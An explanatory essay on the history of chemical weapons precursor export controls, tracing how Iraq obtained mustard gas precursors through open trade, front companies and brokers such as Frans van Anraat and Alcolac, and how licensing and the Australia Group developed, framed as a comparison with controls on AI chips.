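# Precursor controls against Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo, and what they suggest about consumer and older GPUs

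## What is a precursor control?

A precursor is a chemical that can be made into a chemical weapon. A precursor control is a rule that requires a licence, a report or a check before a company sells or ships a precursor on an official list. Several governments wrote such rules in the mid-1980s, after a United Nations team found in 1984 that Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran. Iraq had obtained some of the ingredients through legal trade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

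Iraq kept buying precursor chemicals after export controls on them took effect. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo bought its materials inside Japan, where export controls did not apply, and made its own sarin, a nerve agent. The two cases have recently drawn interest from outside chemistry because the United States restricts exports of the fastest artificial intelligence chips, while many older or slower graphics processors (GPUs) remain on ordinary sale. In both fields, a determined buyer may be able to use widely available goods to obtain something controlled. Whether the similarity goes further depends on how the chemical controls worked.

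### A chemical with two markets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines a precursor very broadly, as any reactant that takes part "at any stage and by whatever method" in producing a toxic chemical. *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, defines precursors more narrowly, as chemicals for making toxic agents that also have civilian uses. These civilian uses make control hard. Trade officials call a product with both civilian and weapons uses a dual-use good.

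Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, in photographic developer, ballpoint pen ink and textiles. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, a blistering agent that armies have used since the First World War. An ink maker and a weapons program can order it from the same catalogue, and the product itself doesn't show how the buyer will use it.

The trade in such substances runs to tons because of the way the chemical industry is built. Most chemical companies sell to other companies, which turn what they buy into something else, and a plant that runs all year orders its inputs by the truckload. Prices are correspondingly low. In the American shipments of 1987 and 1988 that GAO itemised, thiodiglycol sold for roughly $1,100 to $1,800 a ton. Its table of 50 precursors gives a civilian use for all but three: flame retardants, insecticides, cosmetics, textile softeners, paper. (For many of them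 the entry is only "organic synthesis", which tells an inspector very little.)

In law, any chemical that someone intends for weapons counts as a chemical weapon, even if no list mentions it. The OPCW calls this the general purpose criterion. The same drum of thiodiglycol can therefore be lawful or a banned weapon, depending on what its holder intends to do with it. Customs officers cannot inspect intent, so a working control has to rely on things they can see, such as the name of the substance, the quantity, the buyer and the destination.

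### What each part of a control can reveal

A full control has four parts: a list, a licence, an end-user certificate and a check on delivery.

Officials can quickly check whether a chemical is on the list. The best-known list is kept by the Australia Group, an informal group of states that has harmonised such controls since 1985. Its *Export Control List* (2025) has 91 entries, the first of which is thiodiglycol. A match gives officials reason to examine a shipment, but they learn nothing from it about the buyer, and they can fail to find the match at all. In February 1988 Alcolac, a chemical company in Baltimore, applied for licences to export thiodiglycol under an alternative name. The attached papers identified the chemical properly, but the alternative name was missing from the American list, and Commerce Department staff concluded that the export needed no licence. Officials later added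 the name. The Australia Group now prints a registry number beside each chemical and states that the control applies whatever name or number a seller uses, since some forms and mixtures of a listed chemical have numbers of their own. Enforcement officers also need help to identify these materials in cargo, which is largely why the United States Government produced the *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024).

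A licence requirement means the exporter has to tell the government about a sale before it happens. GAO described how the American system handled an application around 1990. A computer checked key words in it against lists that investigators and intelligence agencies had compiled, and did so again just before approval. In between, a licensing officer looked up the rules and precedents and could refer the case to other departments. In a few cases, American staff abroad visited the buyer before the government decided.

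Between March 1989 and February 1991 the Commerce Department approved 294 applications to export precursors, worth about $112 million, and denied none. It returned ten more without action, a category that includes applications withdrawn to avoid a denial, and buyers who expected a refusal had good reason not to apply. The absence of denials is therefore weak evidence about whether the system turned back many or few weapons buyers. It does show how much of the licensed trade officials judged harmless. A licence does not establish that the application was true. Alcolac's application named Mexico and Argentina as the destinations of a cargo bound for Iran.

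An end-user certificate, a buyer's signed statement of who will use a good and for what, is meant to narrow that gap. British exporters must obtain one before sending certain precursors to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Export Control Organisation's *End user certificate for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 chemicals* is the blank form. The buyer states the quantity, the specific purpose, the place of use and how long the supply should last. An official of the buying company signs a promise that the chemicals will serve no weapons purpose and that the company will not pass them on, and the buyer's government countersigns and stamps the form. The American rule, set out in the eCFR's *End-Use Certificate reporting requirements under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, is similar. The importing government issues the certificate, and the exporter must hold it before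 shipping but has until seven days after the export to send the US government a copy.

The most useful line on the British form is probably the one for how long the supply should last. An official who knows the ink trade can compare the tonnage with the stated use and ask why a small factory is ordering ten years' worth. The certificate also records who signed a false statement, which helps a prosecutor later. But it is still only a promise, and a front company can sign one too. Where the weapons program belongs to the state, the ministry that stamps the form answers to the same government.

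The check on delivery is the only one in which someone goes to look at the goods. American officials make pre-licence checks to establish that a buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as stated. The officer's findings lead to a rating of "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". "Unverified" covers cases in which the officer could not get in, find the buyer or establish what had happened to the goods. Chemicals are hard to verify this way because an honest buyer uses them up, so an empty store room is consistent with the buyer having made either ink or mustard gas.

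Such visits are rare. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, against 1,786,369 exports, or about one in ten thousand. This ratio makes checks look rarer than they are, since the total appears to include every export, most of which would need no licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) made a more relevant comparison and found that officials had checked about 6 percent of the dual-use licences they approved for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. During visits, officials often did not check the conditions attached to the licence. China also restricted access to sites, and a company with a bad result could still get its next licence. The Commerce Department improved its training and checklists in response, but follow-up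 is still poor. Of the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong that the 2026 audit reviewed, covering five years, 23 had never taken place, and in 13 cases with unsatisfactory results officials had not put the buyers on the bureau's watch list.

### Two ways round a list

Someone who wants a listed chemical and cannot openly ask for it has two options.

One way around a precursor control is to get the listed good anyway, through civilian trade. The buyer poses as an ink maker, works through a broker, or ships the goods through a country that attracts no attention. Alcolac's earlier sales included 30 tons of thiodiglycol that left for Greece in early 1987 and went on to Iran. American law at the time required a licence to send the chemical to Iran or Iraq but not to Greece, so no American official had an application to examine. This method relies on hiding the real buyer, use or destination,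 and better certificates, wider licensing and more visits all make it harder.

The other option is in-house synthesis, which means buying unlisted goods and making the listed one from them. This takes more chemists, space and time than buying the finished precursor, but every purchase can be lawful and truthfully described. Better paperwork doesn't prevent it, because the unlisted goods don't require any.

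A control list can be extended one step back, to the goods used to make the listed ones, but each step back brings in more innocent buyers. A chemical close to the finished weapon usually has few other uses, while one further back feeds many industries. The schedules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* follow this pattern. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use, Schedule 2 for those that industry does not make in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes, and Schedule 3 for those that it may make in such quantities. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2. The schedules are only a rough guide to distance from the weapon, because they also depend on toxicity and past use. Still, one ground for putting a chemical in Schedule 3, a step further back, is its importance in making the precursors in Schedule 2.

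Extra buyers make enforcement harder, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 50 firms buy a listed chemical, that one of them works for a weapons program, and that officials can investigate ten buyers a year. If they choose at random, they have a one in five chance of investigating the right firm. If they instead control a more general chemical with 5,000 buyers, the chance falls to one in 500. Good intelligence improves on random choice, but extra buyers make it less effective too. If officials ran an annual screening that wrongly flagged one innocent firm in a hundred, they would get about one false alarm every two years among the 50 firms, and about 50 a year among the 5,000. If the listed chemical can be made from more than one starting material, officials also have more chemicals to control.

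Legislators have responded by setting looser rules for chemicals with more general uses. American rules, as the eCFR summarises them, prohibit exports of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, but allow exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries with an end-use certificate. The governments that run these controls also want ordinary trade to flourish. The Australia Group's *International export regulations and controls* says that the group's work does not hinder legitimate commerce, a claim that would be hard to defend if its members required licences for every common industrial input.

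### Stopping, slowing and seeing

Whether a control has worked depends on what its makers wanted it to do, and official statements of purpose often combine several aims. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said that Cold War controls existed to "prevent or delay" improvements in Warsaw Pact forces, which are two different aims. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for Congress, made a more modest claim, that export controls could not completely block the spread of such weapons but made proliferation harder.

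A precursor control can have three distinct aims. It can stop a program before it produces a weapon. It can make the program slower or more expensive by forcing the buyer to pay middlemen, wait for supplies or build its own plant. It can also expose the program, when a strange application, a worried seller or a forged certificate draws someone's attention. Each aim needs its own evidence. For instance, to claim that a control slowed a program, one has to estimate how fast the program would have gone without it, which nobody can observe directly.

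In April 1988 the US Customs Service, acting on intelligence, intercepted Alcolac's last cargo, about 118 tons of thiodiglycol on its way to Iran. Customs officers secretly replaced the chemical with water and let the containers continue through Singapore and Pakistan to Iran. This stopped the consignment but not the trade, since 635 tons in earlier shipments had already reached Iran and Iraq.

The case provides little evidence about whether precursor controls slow buyers down. The loads that went to Iran cost about $1,700 a ton and those that went to Iraq about $1,140. This difference doesn't show that evading the rules raised the price, because both sets of buyers were evading them. The Iranian loads were also smaller and came through a different broker, which could explain the difference.

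The containers of water did expose a route and the people involved in it. Courts convicted several brokers of breaking export law and Alcolac's export manager of falsifying documents, and the company paid a fine of $438,000. The licence rule made the exports illegal, but the tip about them came from intelligence. GAO found that until mid-1990 the Customs Service had made virtually no spot checks of chemical containers on the docks, and that officials relied heavily on exporters to report suspicious orders.

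These aims can also conflict. Refusing a licence stops one shipment, but the buyer learns to use a different name next time. A program that switches from buying a listed chemical to in-house synthesis will probably lose months or years, but its orders then go to suppliers who have no reason to report them, and licensing officers never see them.

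## How did Iraq buy the chemicals for its weapons?

Iraq got its precursors through civilian trade. About 95 percent of the precursors it used to make chemical weapons came from abroad, according to the *Compendium*, a history of Iraq's weapons programs by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that ran the last inspections there, in 2002 and 2003. For years Iraqi officials ordered directly from foreign companies. After supplier countries began to require licences, Iraq came to rely on front companies, brokers and false papers.

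UNMOVIC based its procurement chapter on Iraq's 2002 declaration and omitted the names of supplier countries, companies and people. Court records include some of these names and can be used to check a few of the quantities.

### Buying in the open

Iraq began to modernise its industry and armed forces in the early 1970s, and its weapons programs developed within the same state-run complex. Foreign companies saw Iraq as a good customer because the government controlled the country's oil, the petrochemical industry was growing fast, and the country's credit was sound. No international controls covered dual-use chemicals in the 1970s and early 1980s, so an order for a precursor looked much like any other order from a country that was building factories.

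Iraq's buying process was simple. Some Iraqi weapons establishments had to go through a supervising agency, but the chemical weapons program had permission to buy directly. Its officials opened an account at an Iraqi bank, usually the Central Bank or the Rafidain Bank, and a matching account abroad. They negotiated with the supplier and signed a contract, and the supplier normally arranged the shipping to Iraq.

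Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major technology, equipment or materials that went directly into Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. The suppliers included private companies, government agencies and individual brokers. About 80 foreign bank branches took part in the transactions, and dozens of freight companies moved the goods. These totals cover all three programs, so they overstate the number of firms that sold to the chemical program.

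Foreign contractors also designed most of the plants in which Iraq made chemical agents, and the vast majority of the processing equipment came from abroad. Some deals were for turnkey facilities, which a contractor builds and hands over ready to run. The chemical program ordered equipment specifically for weapons work, which in principle gave suppliers more signs of what it was for. The biological program took most of its production equipment from Iraqi civilian facilities that had bought it for legitimate purposes.

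In 1983 the Dutch company KBS Holland sold Iraq 500 tons of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. The chemical was not yet on the Dutch control list, so KBS needed no licence. Early in 1984 Iraq placed another large order, which KBS turned down on the advice of the Dutch foreign ministry, though it continued its other business with Iraq. People who looked back at the 1983 order took its unusual size as a sign that Iraq wanted the chemical for mustard gas. It is unclear whether anyone at KBS drew that conclusion at the time. In 2005 the Dutch justice minister rejected calls for a prosecution that might have settled the question.

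UNMOVIC found that some suppliers knew what Iraq would do with their goods and that many did not. It gives no proportions, and the difference between knowing and not asking was probably unclear. Suppliers could also have taken encouragement from their own governments. In 1983 the Dutch trade minister, Frits Bolkestein, visited the Baghdad International Fair and signed an agreement to extend economic and technical cooperation. Stop Wapenhandel writes that the Dutch government already knew by then that Iraq was using poison gas.

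### Fronts, brokers and third countries

Once licensing began in 1984, Iraq changed who placed the orders, where they went and how much they were for.

Iraq's fronts were often real organisations with a believable civilian reason to buy, so an official who checked whether the buyer existed would have found that it did. The State Organisation for Oil Refineries and Gas Industry handled contracts for the chemical weapons program under cover of the oil industry. A trading agency, the Technical and Scientific Materiel Importation Division, bought for a research centre that housed the biological program. Iraq also matched the front to the goods. It imported some laboratory equipment through the ministries of agriculture, oil and health, and machine tools for missiles through the ministry of industry.

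Brokers put more companies between Iraq and the manufacturer. They had offices in third countries, and contracts and end-user certificates could name a front or a foreign trading company instead of the Iraqi program. The trading company bought from the manufacturer on the broker's behalf. Freight handlers could then move the cargo through several countries to one of Iraq's neighbours, where an Iraqi shipping company collected it. Each firm saw a sale to the next firm, and the manufacturer might never deal with an Iraqi.

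The number of links depended on where the manufacturer was, how sensitive the goods were and what the local rules required. Each link needed its own bank accounts, and Iraq's costs rose in proportion. To avoid some of these accounts and costs, Iraq paid brokers in cash when they would accept it. Iraqi institutions abroad received the money, and officials, most of whom had ties to the intelligence service, paid it out.

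Iraq largely avoided states with working controls by buying from companies or subsidiaries in states that had none or had not fully applied them. It also tried to buy more of some goods than it needed because it expected supplies to become harder to get. It tried to buy foreign companies for their technology as well, though UNMOVIC gives no example of a completed purchase.

UNMOVIC estimates that more than 1,000 metric tons of precursors reached Iraq through these chains. In one known case, a false end-user certificate was enough to obtain several hundred tons of a key precursor from a single foreign supplier. UNMOVIC's estimate is best read as a minimum, since Dutch courts later found that one broker alone had delivered 1,116 tons of one chemical. According to Stop Wapenhandel, prosecutors had charged him with delivering 2,360 tons of precursors in all.

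In 1984 another Dutch company, Melchemie, accepted an order from an Iraqi state company for 60 tons of a chemical that had just started to require a licence. Stop Wapenhandel reports that the foreign ministry and others had warned the firm repeatedly. Melchemie shipped the chemical through Italy, but deliveries stalled after two loads of ten tons. Dutch investigators raided the company in 1985 after a tip from the CIA. A court fined it 100,000 guilders, about 45,000 euros, and imposed a suspended one-year closure. Stop Wapenhandel, citing Iraq's declaration to the UN, says the firm still went on supplying chemicals to Iraq.

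### Frans van Anraat

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, was the broker who delivered the 1,116 tons. According to the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan between April 1984 and August 1988 and sold it to the Iraqi government through companies in several countries. The decision rejected his final appeal and reproduces long passages of the Dutch judgment against him.

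The Hague Court of Appeal found that Iraq's other suppliers of thiodiglycol had stopped in 1984 at the latest. Van Anraat's first cargo reached Iraq towards the summer of 1985, and he supplied about 197 tons that year. By early 1988 he had made twenty shipments under three letters of credit, an ordinary trade instrument in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the shipping papers are in order. His customers included an Iraqi firm with ties to the oil ministry, according to the summary of the appeal judgment in the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The firm's ties to the ministry fit UNMOVIC's description of the oil industry as cover.

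Iraq's program had once bought from suppliers across the industrial world, but from 1985 it depended on van Anraat alone for new stocks of thiodiglycol, its main mustard gas precursor. Over the whole decade, he supplied less than half of the thiodiglycol Iraq bought. The appeal court put his share of deliveries between 1980 and 1988 at 38 percent or more. In a later case about his profits, The Hague District Court (2011) used a total of 3,225 tons imported during the 1980s, which Iraq had declared in 1995. Iraq attributed 1,400 of those tons to van Anraat, but the court counted only the 1,116 that prosecutors had proved.

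On either count, other sellers provided more than half of Iraq's thiodiglycol. If they had all stopped by the end of 1984, as the courts found, Iraq bought most of it in the open phase or in the first months of licensing. These shares are based on Iraq's declared total, which Iraq had reasons to understate, and any hidden purchases could change them.

The Dutch courts held that van Anraat knew, at least from 1986, that Iraq was turning his deliveries into mustard gas and would use it in the war, according to NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*, a press report on the final Dutch ruling. In a 2003 magazine interview he admitted supplying the chemicals but denied knowing that they were going to Iraq, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. But Stop Wapenhandel writes that in certain interviews he admitted that he eventually knew how Iraq would use them. The appeal judges thought he had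 no sympathy for Iraq's aims and had acted only for money.

Italian police first arrested Van Anraat in January 1989, soon after his last deliveries, at the request of the United States. Prosecutors there charged him and a New Jersey man, Nicholas Defino, with seven counts each over thiodiglycol sales to Iran and Iraq. The US attorney described false export declarations, invented destinations and sham companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient*. Van Anraat fled to Baghdad before trial, and American customs officials believed that he kept buying precursors for Iraq from there. He lived in Baghdad until the 2003 invasion, then returned to Amsterdam on a travel document from the Dutch embassy. Dutch prosecutors opened a case after he had talked to journalists.

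In December 2005, more than seventeen years after his last delivery, a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because, according to the International Crimes Database, the evidence did not show he knew when he made the deliveries that they would contribute to attacks aimed at destroying the Kurdish population. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Supreme Court cut it by six months because the proceedings had lasted too long.

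At trial, the presiding judge also said that van Anraat could not defend himself by arguing that Iraq would have carried out the attacks without him, as Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reports. The appeal court explained that under Dutch law an accomplice's help need not be indispensable, as long as it made the crime easier. The convictions therefore establish that Iraq did depend on van Anraat, but not that it would have failed to find another supplier.

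Van Anraat's profits give a rough idea of what a broker could charge. Prosecutors estimated that he had made about 1.09 million euros on thiodiglycol, or roughly 970 euros a ton on the proven deliveries, before deducting any further costs he could document. If that estimate was about right, his margin was of the same order as the price that Alcolac, the American manufacturer, charged for the loads that went to Iraq. His lawyer put the figure much lower, at $300,000 to $400,000 for all his chemical sales from 1984 to 1987. Van Anraat had no accounts to support either number.

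The district court ordered Van Anraat to pay the state 3,493 euros. The law in force in the 1980s allowed the court to take only profits from the proven crimes, so it had to estimate how much of his thiodiglycol had gone into the weapons used in nine attacks. In 2013 a civil judge awarded sixteen victims 25,000 euros each, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat sentenced to pay euro 25,000.00 in damages*, a notice by their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. An appeal court later upheld the ruling.

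### Alcolac and its customer in Brooklyn

Much of van Anraat's thiodiglycol came from Alcolac, the Baltimore company whose sales to Iran showed how exporters could mislead licensing officers. A US appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, put the quantity at 538 tons in four shipments in 1987 and 1988 (*Adams v. Alcolac*, 2020). That would be nearly half of the Dutch courts' total, if they counted all of it.

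The buyer, the NuKraft Mercantile Corporation of Brooklyn, said the chemical was for textile makers in Western Europe. The drums went from Norfolk, Virginia, to Antwerp and Rotterdam, according to JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*. From there they went to Jordan and on to Iraq. Like the cargo that Alcolac had sent by way of Greece, the sale needed no special licence because of its stated destination. A general licence was enough for Western Europe, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient* reported.

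NuKraft was a less convincing front than an Iraqi oil agency. American investigators found no incorporation papers or industrial listing for it, and described Defino as one of its principals. The main question in two lawsuits became how much Alcolac's staff understood about this customer.

Kurdish victims of the gas attacks sued Alcolac. In *Aziz v. Alcolac*, Judge Diaz (2011) summarised their allegations, which the court had to treat as true at that stage. They alleged that Alcolac had known since 1982 that thiodiglycol could be used to make mustard gas, and that officials from the Customs Service and the State Department had warned it about the export restrictions. They also alleged that Alcolac had never dealt with NuKraft before, and knew that NuKraft was a shell created to send the chemical to Europe and then elsewhere and that NuKraft planned to order three to six million pounds more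 each year. Alcolac's officials said in 1989 that the chemicals had gone to the Middle East without their knowledge.

American veterans of the 1991 Gulf War brought the other suit. They argued that Alcolac knew or had reason to know that the cargoes were probably bound for a forbidden country, but they eventually conceded that the company "may not have known" that the country was Iraq. The two cases suggest that Alcolac had strong grounds for suspicion, but they do not prove that it knew who the final customer was.

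Alcolac pleaded guilty in February 1989, less than a year after its last shipment to NuKraft. The single charge concerned an order from another buyer, the German company Colimex, apparently for the Iran-bound cargo that customs officers replaced with water. That order was about ten times larger than any Alcolac had received before. At the plea hearing, the government also presented facts about a sale to NuKraft of chemicals it believed had reached Iraq, but it did not prosecute Alcolac for that sale.

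Both lawsuits failed. The Kurdish plaintiffs relied on two statutes. Diaz and his colleagues held that the first, which lets victims sue over torture, applies only to individuals, not companies. Under the second statute, a supplier is liable for aiding a violation of international law only if its purpose was to help. The veterans lost because one federal statute excludes injuries from acts of war, and because they had no evidence that Alcolac had agreed to anything beyond an illegal export. The export law does not give injured people a right to sue over violations.

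The Dutch judges had convicted van Anraat because he knew what his deliveries would ordinarily lead to, without finding that he wanted that result. A trader who knew how a buyer would use his goods and did not care could therefore go to prison in the Netherlands, while a company in the same position could defeat a lawsuit in the United States. The comparison is inexact because criminal and civil cases follow different rules. Still, a seller who asked no questions in the 1980s faced penalties that were uncertain and mostly far off.

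The evidence about German suppliers is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case* reported that investigations during the Gulf War indicated German companies had provided key ingredients for Iraq's chemical arsenal. It blamed lax export controls and a cozy relationship between industry and government. The three Germans were sentenced over a plant in Libya. Their sentences show that German courts did eventually punish sales of this kind, but not what any German supplier to Iraq knew.

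### The records the trade left behind

Longer chains of intermediaries hid the final buyer from the manufacturer, but they also created more records, because each extra broker, bank and freight company kept contracts, invoices and customs forms. UN inspectors who later tried to reconstruct Iraq's programs found traces of past purchases in Iraqi ministries and banks, in the suppliers' countries and in the countries the goods had passed through.

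The inspectors began mainly with information from the governments of former suppliers, then traced shipments and payments. Shipping marks on crates often contained a code for the end user, and the codes on bank accounts and letters of credit identified which Iraqi organisation had paid. The inspectors also interviewed people ranging from senior managers to the truck drivers who had carried the cargo. Because Iraqi officials did not know exactly what the inspectors had already learned, they sometimes named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

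Suppliers' records helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of chemical processing equipment that Iraq had not declared. When investigating the biological program, inspectors used the original packaging of materials found in Iraq to trace a supplier and learned how much bacterial growth medium it had sold. They used the figures to press Iraq, which in 1995 finally disclosed elements of its offensive program. Some governments cooperated less than others, and several parts of the procurement effort remained unexplained.

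The inspectors could search Iraqi offices and bank branches, question their staff and compare records from several countries, which export officials in the 1980s could not do. A licensing officer in 1987 usually had the exporter's application and the name of the next company in the chain.

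## Did export controls slow Iraq down?

Export licensing probably slowed Iraq's chemical weapons program, but nobody has shown by how much. UNMOVIC concluded that licensing "significantly slowed down and limited" Iraq's buying before 1991 but did not stop it. The commission did not estimate the delay in months or the shortfall in tons. The controls it assessed were also much weaker than today's. For most of the 1980s, they covered few chemicals, varied by country and often applied only to cargoes openly addressed to Iran or Iraq.

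### The first controls

The UN team that investigated chemical weapons use in the Iran-Iraq war published its report on 26 March 1984, and Britain acted within three weeks. On 12 April the trade minister, Paul Channon, announced that exporters would need a licence to send any of eight chemicals to Iran or Iraq, according to Hansard (1984), the parliamentary record. The order took effect at once, initially for six months, and Channon promised to grant licences only for genuine industrial uses. He conceded that the chemicals were "freely available from a number of countries", so Iraq could look for another supplier if Britain refused a licence. Britain was pressing its European partners and other industrial countries to act too.

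Several governments restricted precursor exports that year, each with its own list. American exporters needed licences for five chemicals from April and for three more from September, GAO reported. The European Commission proposed a single rule for the whole European Community, but the member states' foreign ministers rejected it. Bernard Adam describes the dispute in a chapter of *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991), edited by Zanders and Remacle. France, Denmark and Greece in particular held that the Community had no authority over such exports. The governments then agreed among themselves to keep five chemicals from Iran and Iraq, each through its own national rules. Britain controlled those five and three others, so a company could, in principle, lawfully sell Iraq one of the other three from a member state that controlled only the five.

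These first controls treated both sides in the war alike. Adam writes that the UN team confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun but did not say who had used them. According to the Australia Group's own history, however, the team found that Iraq had. If Adam is right, governments had no official finding to justify singling out Iraq.

European countries' control lists still differed at the end of 1987. An industry comparison that Adam cites found that Portugal controlled only the original five chemicals, while Italy controlled 14, Britain 15 and the Netherlands 24. By 1990 Belgium, France and Portugal each controlled nine and West Germany 42. Adam got much of this from anonymous sources in industry and Brussels, so the figures may be rough. He doubted that the long German list meant strict control. The trade ministry handled 41 of the 42 chemicals on its own, and recent arms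 scandals had persuaded him that this kind of supervision was largely nominal.

Exempting some destinations did at least as much harm as leaving chemicals off the control lists. The United States already required a licence to export thiodiglycol to Iran or Iraq, and in July 1987 it extended the requirement to every country outside NATO and the Australia Group. This changed little, as GAO's table of Alcolac's diverted cargoes shows. All four loads that reached Iraq, 541 tons in total, left after the change, between October 1987 and February 1988, but they needed no licence because their declared destinations in Western Europe were exempt. A load of 64 tons that left for Singapore in September 1987 did need a licence, but nobody applied for one, and the load ended up in Iran.

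### How the common list grew

According to the Australia Group, Australia proposed a meeting of the countries with controls because their rules differed and buyers were already trying to get round them. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 and agreed only that it was worth exploring how to make existing controls more effective. Bob Mathews, a scientist in Australia's defence research organisation, drew up the first common list of precursors that year, the historian David Lee writes in *The Australia Group at 40*, published by Pearls and Irritations.

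The Group had no charter and could not issue or refuse a licence. It worked by consensus, and each government decided how to apply what the members had agreed. The Group still works this way, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025). The members have since added provisions for goods that are not on any list and a "no undercut" policy, under which one country should not approve a sale that another has refused.

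By May 1989 the Group had identified 50 useful precursors, but its members had agreed to license only nine of them, the core list, for all destinations. Some governments also required licences for the other 41, the warning list, while others only sent the names to their chemical companies and asked them to be careful. In October 1990, 101 tons of sodium cyanide, a warning-list chemical, passed through Antwerp from West Germany, with Iran as the official destination. Belgium did not require a transit licence for it. Zanders, who studied Belgium's role in the trade, reports that the embarrassed government extended its controls to the rest of the warning list that month.

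| Date | Who applied or agreed the control | Chemicals | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1984 | Britain | 8 | Iran and Iraq |
| 1984 | European Community governments | 5 | Iran and Iraq |
| 1984 | United States | 5, later 8 | Iran and Iraq |
| May 1989 | Australia Group | 9 of 50 identified | All destinations, with exemptions |
| December 1990 | Australia Group | 14 of 50 | All destinations, with exemptions |
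| May 1991 | Australia Group | 50, by the end of the year | All destinations, with exemptions |
| October 2025 | Australia Group | 91 | Common list of 42 countries and the EU |

The number of entries rose more than elevenfold between Britain's order and the 2025 edition. The real growth is slightly smaller, because several of the Australia Group's entries are salts of chemicals that are listed separately. All eight chemicals that Channon named are still on the list. At its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group (2026) announced further updates to its control lists and welcomed Albania and Montenegro as the first countries since 2015 to pledge formally to follow its rules without being members.

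A scandal over Libya produced much of the early growth in controls. At the end of 1988 the United States confirmed that a plant Western companies had helped build near Rabta, Libya, was a chemical weapons factory. The West German foreign minister wrote to the European Commission on 31 January 1989 to revive its failed 1984 proposal, and by 20 February the Community had a regulation covering eight chemicals. The regulation set minimum controls that member states could exceed. Adam took the speed as proof that the obstacle had been political. He also noticed that chemical companies complained that uneven rules put some of them at a disadvantage, yet lobbied against common rules because they expected those to be stricter.

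The strictest controls came too late to matter for Iraq. Its war with Iran ended in August 1988, and the United Nations banned nearly all trade with it in August 1990. Nine months later, the Group's members agreed to control all 50 chemicals for all destinations.

### Signs of a shortage

UNMOVIC reports that Iraq's chemical program began to run short of precursors and production equipment in the late 1980s, largely because of new export controls in the countries where it preferred to buy. The biological program also failed to buy large fermentation vessels for a plant of its own, and a separate agreement on missile technology delayed several missile projects. Because three programs that needed different goods had trouble in the same years, a single unreliable supplier or bad contract is a less likely explanation.

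However, UNMOVIC's chapter relies on Iraq's own declaration, and Iraq had reason to stress its shortages because they would help convince inspectors that it had made fewer weapons. The inspectors could compare Iraq's account with suppliers' records, but the chapter does not identify the chemicals that ran short or the plants that stood idle as a result.

Thiodiglycol, the precursor with the best trade records, does not fit the account very well. Iraq had a gap of perhaps half a year between the last of its earlier suppliers in 1984 and van Anraat's first cargo in 1985. This is the closest thing to a measured delay in the whole case, though Iraq may have had enough in stock to keep working through it. Supply then recovered, and the four Alcolac loads left the United States within five months. Iraq was probably not short of thiodiglycol in the last years of the war, at least until American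 customs officers caught Alcolac in the spring of 1988.

UNMOVIC says that Australia Group members began to license chemical manufacturing equipment later in the 1980s, but GAO found that Germany was the only country with formal licensing of such equipment before the United States acted in March 1991. If GAO is right, Iraq's shortage of equipment came either from the German rules, which would have hurt if German firms were important suppliers, or from companies that were cautious even though no law required it. The second is plausible, since the United States and the Group had published guidelines on which kinds of order companies should distrust. If a company turned down an order because of the guidelines, there would be no refused license application to count, so their effect is very hard to measure.

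UNMOVIC had firmer grounds for its finding that licensing exports on the basis of end-user certificates, without on-site verification, could not fully solve the problem of trans-shipment. In trans-shipment, cargo declared for one country is sent on to another. An exporting government could check the certificate, but it had no inspectors at the port where the drums changed ships.

GAO's 1991 assessment of chemical weapons programs worldwide looks worse for the controls. The number of countries with confirmed programs had risen from about five in 1984 to more than 20, while the controls were spreading. The US Navy's intelligence director publicly listed 14 countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact that probably had an offensive chemical weapons capability, and said that ten more might be developing or seeking one. GAO credited the Australia Group with some success in improving and aligning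 national rules, but argued that controls needed much broader agreement to work because precursors and equipment were widely available on the world market.

The number of countries with chemical weapons programs is a poor measure of delay. A program that controls have set back by three years counts the same as one they have not delayed, and nobody knows how many countries would have had programs without controls. The count was also doubtful. The CIA refused to meet GAO's auditors to discuss the subject. Zanders warned that there was little certainty about which states had chemical weapons, since many of the claims came from leaked American intelligence documents. The Reagan administration had made some of its accusations while it was seeking support for new American chemical weapons.

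### Making precursors at home

Export controls gave Iraq another reason to want its own chemical plants, but it had wanted them well before anyone controlled the trade. In the mid-1970s, according to Zanders, it tried to buy a complete pesticide factory from the United States and Europe.

It is unclear how far Iraq planned to make its own precursors. UNMOVIC's procurement history describes a deliberate effort at self-reliance in munitions. Iraq learned to make artillery and bomb casings with machinery and components it had imported for conventional weapons, although it kept importing munitions too. The same history gives no target, budget or timetable for precursors. In practice, Iraq imported about 95 percent of its precursors and made the rest itself.

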